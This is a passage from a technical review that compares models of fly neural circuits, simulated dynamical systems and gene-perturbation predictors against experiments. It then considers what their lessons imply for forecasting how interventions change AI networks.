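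Fewer experiments tested silencing. The model predicted that silencing any one of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and five of the six had this effect. It predicted no such effect for five other neurons, and this was correct for four. Earlier experiments had shown that five cell types were necessary for the response to sugar, but the model predicted that silencing would reduce MN9's firing by more than 20% for only three of them. In the simulations, silencing one neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. Shiu and colleagues infer that stronger signals make the circuit more redundant, which would hide a neuron's role much as backup heads hide the role of a Name Mover head.

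They tested 164 predictions in all, including ones about which neurons respond to a taste, and 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106 activation tests, most of which had the easy answer "no", 84% agreed. Some of the experimental results were already known, but the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit it to them.

A few of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to block the response to strong sugar, which bitter-sensing neurons do block. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that this neuron would respond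 robustly only to the first group, although the synapse counts would suggest that both groups activate it.

The model's accuracy depends on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 simulations, instead of all of them. Changing the free parameter by 30% lowered overall accuracy only slightly, to 85–88%. The assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits mattered more. Reversing it removed the predicted suppression by bitter and Ir94e neurons and raised the false alarm rate in the activation tests from 1% to 16%.

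Some of the model's errors seem to follow from what it leaves out. Activating the cell type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicts no effect. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which in turn inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In a real fly, Phantom may lift this inhibition by quieting Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed to predict the importance of the cell type Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides only in Usnea. This had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

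All these forecasts are coarse. Most are about whether something happens or increases, and Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### A fly visual system trained to detect motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a connectome but fills in the unknown quantities by training. Its network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections. The wiring and the sign of each connection are fixed, which leaves 734 unknowns, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers set these by training the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings of neurons.

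The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the predictions of the best ten with results from 26 experimental studies. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, are the first to detect the direction of motion.

The comparisons Lappalainen and colleagues describe use flashes, moving edges and moving bars. These stimuli change what the eye sees without changing the circuit, like giving a language model a new prompt. Agreement with 26 studies is therefore strong evidence about how the neurons respond to images, but it does not test what happens when someone silences a neuron.

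In some of the 50 versions, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it responds to downward motion, and in a third group it has no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the first two were almost equally good at it. These two groups differ in how Mi4 and Mi9, two cells that inhibit T4c, respond to light. In the upward group, Mi4 responds more to brightening and Mi9 more to darkening, and in the downward group this is reversed. The two groups would therefore probably predict different effects from silencing Mi4, although they have the same wiring and do the same task. Recording from T4c alone would be enough to choose the group in which Mi4 and Mi9 respond as they do in flies.

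### Attractors that the circuit does not have

When researchers lack a connectome, they often train an artificial network to reproduce recorded activity and then study the network in place of the brain. The recordings usually cover only a small fraction of the relevant neurons. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

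The researchers used two circuits that add up an input over time and store the total. The first is a line attractor, in which feedback sustains activity that can stay at any point along a line. The second passes activity from each stage of a chain to the next, without feedback. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both looked like line attractors. A common test for a line attractor divides a model's slowest time constant, a measure of how long activity takes to fade, by its second slowest. A ratio above 2 counts as evidence of one. The ratio was above 64 for both models, although the chain contains no attractor.

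The error comes from having too few variables to copy the real mechanism. Suppose activity in a single neuron fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A chain of 100 neurons can hold a signal for about a second by passing it along, but a chain of five can hold it for only about 50 milliseconds. To remember for longer, a small model needs feedback. If a unit feeds a fraction λ of its activity back to itself, then

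time constant = 10 milliseconds / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, one unit can hold a signal for a second. A small model fitted to slow activity therefore tends to use feedback, whether or not the circuit has any.

The two mechanisms respond differently to an intervention. If the 90th neuron of the chain is stimulated, the effect disappears after about 100 milliseconds because the signal has only ten stages left to travel. In the self-exciting unit, the effect of any stimulation would last about a second. A researcher who used the self-exciting unit to predict how long the effect lasts in the chain could be wrong by a factor of ten, even though the unit fits the recordings very well.

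Recording few neurons does not always cause this problem. Qian and colleagues found no false attractors when connections were symmetric, meaning any two neurons affect each other equally. In nonlinear circuits without such symmetry, the fitted models could also contain false resting states and false repeating cycles.

Including some of a system's wiring in a model can help predict how the system responds to an intervention. The 2026 paper *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* tested models of a simulated zebrafish by pushing the system into an extreme state and watching it recover. A model with unconstrained wiring relied on false feedback within one group of neurons and oscillated when the true circuit did not. Another model received a list of which connections into that group existed, but not their strengths. It correctly inferred the pattern of strengths and closely followed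 the true response.

Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, treat the recorded neurons as a sample from a larger circuit and estimate a distribution of connection strengths compatible with the recordings, instead of looking for a single answer. Activity alone leaves part of this distribution undetermined, and they suggest that interventions might help determine it.

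### Systems that differ only when pushed

Recording every neuron would not solve a second problem, which García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain with one equation. A system's state x changes at the rate

−(a x³ − c x − d) + b u + noise

where u is an input that the experimenter controls and b is how strongly the system responds to it. When u is 0, b u is 0 whatever the value of b. Two systems that differ only in b therefore behave identically when undisturbed, and no amount of passive recording from either can reveal its b.

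If a and c are 1, d is 0 and there is no noise, the system has two resting states, at −1 and 1. Moving it from −1 to 1 takes a steady push of more than about 0.38. If b is 0.6, an input of 0.4 produces a push of 0.24, and the system stays near −1. If b is 1.45, the same input produces a push of 0.58, and the system crosses to the other state.

García Alanis and colleagues call a model perturbationally valid if it still predicts how a new individual responds to controlled inputs after a little adjustment to that individual. They tested the idea on simulated systems that follow this equation. They trained two neural networks of the same design on 60 systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs with random pushes. For each of 20 new systems, they froze each network and adjusted three numbers describing the system, using between 2 and 100 measurements of how fast x was changing. Where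 possible, about half of these measurements came from periods with an input. They then tested the networks on a push they had not used for the adjustment.

With two to five measurements, the network trained on pushes was clearly better at predicting responses. Its training data covered a wider range of both states and inputs, so the researchers tested the two separately. A network trained on the wider range of states without inputs had an average error of 3.12 in its predicted rates of change. One trained with varied inputs, but only at states from undisturbed runs, had an error of 1.61. Varied inputs were therefore more useful for predicting responses than the wider range of states, although combining the two worked best.

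With two or three measurements, a model with the correct cubic form, fitted only to the new system, found both resting states in none of the 20 systems, while the network trained on pushes found them in 18. By eight measurements, the cubic model was competitive with the network.

A correct forecast can also mislead. In one example, the network trained on undisturbed runs correctly predicted that a push would move a system to its other resting state. But its predicted rates of change were almost the same with and without the push, so it was right for the wrong reason. It also wrongly predicted that much weaker pushes would often succeed.

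The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because a network trained on data without inputs could hardly have learned their effects. The researchers also supplied exact rates of change for a system with one variable, whereas brain recordings are noisy and incomplete.

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, went further by using real stimulation. They model recordings with a few hidden variables and prove that, under certain conditions, interventions determine these variables except for their order, scale and starting point. One condition is that for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention sets one and not the other. The proof also assumes that an intervention cuts a variable off from its own past, which electrical stimulation of a brain may do only approximately.

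Including interventions in the data can't make up for a model that is too simple, however. When Tolle and colleagues fitted a linear model to data from a simulated system with two resting states, the model merged the states into one, even though the data included interventions. A nonlinear model recovered both. The nonlinear method also predicted held-out responses to stimulation in recordings from macaques and people. For the human data, they also report a proof of concept for a stimulation site left out of training. Unlike the fly vision comparisons, these tests used held-out interventions on real brains.

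### Deep models against simple rules in cells

The most direct comparison of large models with simple baselines comes from genetics. In a typical experiment, researchers raise or lower the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Several deep learning models, some pretrained on data from millions of cells, are meant to predict these changes.

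Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of them on an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single results and half the pairs, then forecast the other half. The main baseline just adds the separate effects:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

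If a gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 2 in untreated cells, 3 with A and 4 with B, the rule adds both increases to 2 and forecasts 5 for A and B together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, so the researchers tested these separately. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction if its forecast differed enough from the additive rule's. By this definition, even a rule that always forecasts no change predicts interactions. In the example, it forecasts 2 instead of 5, as if each gene cancelled the other's effect. None of the deep models identified interactions better than the no-change rule. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects,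 and those predictions were usually wrong.

For interventions on genes that were not altered in any training experiment, no deep model consistently outperformed either baseline, a linear model or the average result over all the training experiments. This may be partly because several models gave nearly the same forecast for most genes whatever the intervention.

The best method was a linear model that had learned from interventions in a different type of cell. Pretraining on a large atlas of undisturbed cells helped only a little. These results from real data show the same pattern as the simulated systems with two resting states.

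The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other comparisons broadly agree with it. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep models. *Systema* used ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known treatment.

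These findings conflict with some of the models' original evaluations. For example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that its model beat a no-change rule, a linear network model and an earlier deep model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of the original comparisons were too easy. In one, the linear baseline seems to have predicted no change for every unfamiliar gene. Later work has begun to use harder comparisons, and *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* uses Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model as a baseline.

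The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unresolved and notes that several newer benchmarks have found measures on which the pretrained models do better. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. A biologist looking for the few genes that respond most strongly may need a different model from a biologist who wants the smallest average error.

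### What carries over to AI networks

The biggest difference from brains and cells is that researchers can read and set every component of an AI network exactly, so they can choose what a partial model omits. They can put back any head left out of the circuit for indirect object identification and see whether the forecast improves. Xu and colleagues confirmed what caused their gradient rule's errors by freezing the choice of experts. Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, had to disable a gene in living flies to check whether neuropeptides explained one error in the fly model.

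Access to a language model also gives the exact strength of every connection, which is the main uncertainty in connectome models. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much connection strengths matter in artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained new networks with the same wiring on the same task, without using the original connection strengths. The responses of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Wiring alone would be much less informative about a transformer than about a fly, because every component takes input from a shared stream that all earlier components write to. Like the fly vision comparisons, this test covered responses to inputs and not interventions.

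Models of AI networks can contain false mechanisms even when recordings are complete, because the argument about the chain depends on the partial model being small. Olah's transcoder had access to everything in the network it imitated, but pressure to use few features led it to memorise a repeated input. A surrogate with 32 dimensions could also contain a false mechanism if the real network used many more steps to produce the same response.

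The argument about b applies to AI only in part. Passive data from an AI model can't reveal an idle backup either, but the backup's weights are in the model file, and someone could in principle work out its response from them. Ahmad and colleagues did a little of this when they used weights to predict which later units would respond most to a core neuron. An experimenter studying a brain usually has to intervene and measure the response.

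The gene benchmarks apply most directly to AI models because they concern how to score forecasts and what data to learn from. Adding the components' individual effects also beat a learned forecaster in Tomaszewski's small network, where most pairs of components did not interact. In Ong and colleagues' steering experiments, copying the measured side effects of a similar behaviour worked better than using a surrogate fitted mainly to undisturbed text. In both fields, results from earlier interventions were more useful for forecasting than a large quantity of passive data.

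The success rates for the fly model and for language models are not comparable. The fly model's 91% comes largely from yes-or-no predictions about short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, in a brain with sparse wiring and neurons that biologists had already sorted into types. A prediction of how a language model's answer will change has many more possible outcomes, and the model's attention heads and neurons are not already sorted into types.

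AI most resembles biology when the intervention is further training. The resulting network does not exist at the time of the forecast, so nobody can inspect or test its components. The forecaster has to rely on the current network and on how earlier training runs changed similar ones.
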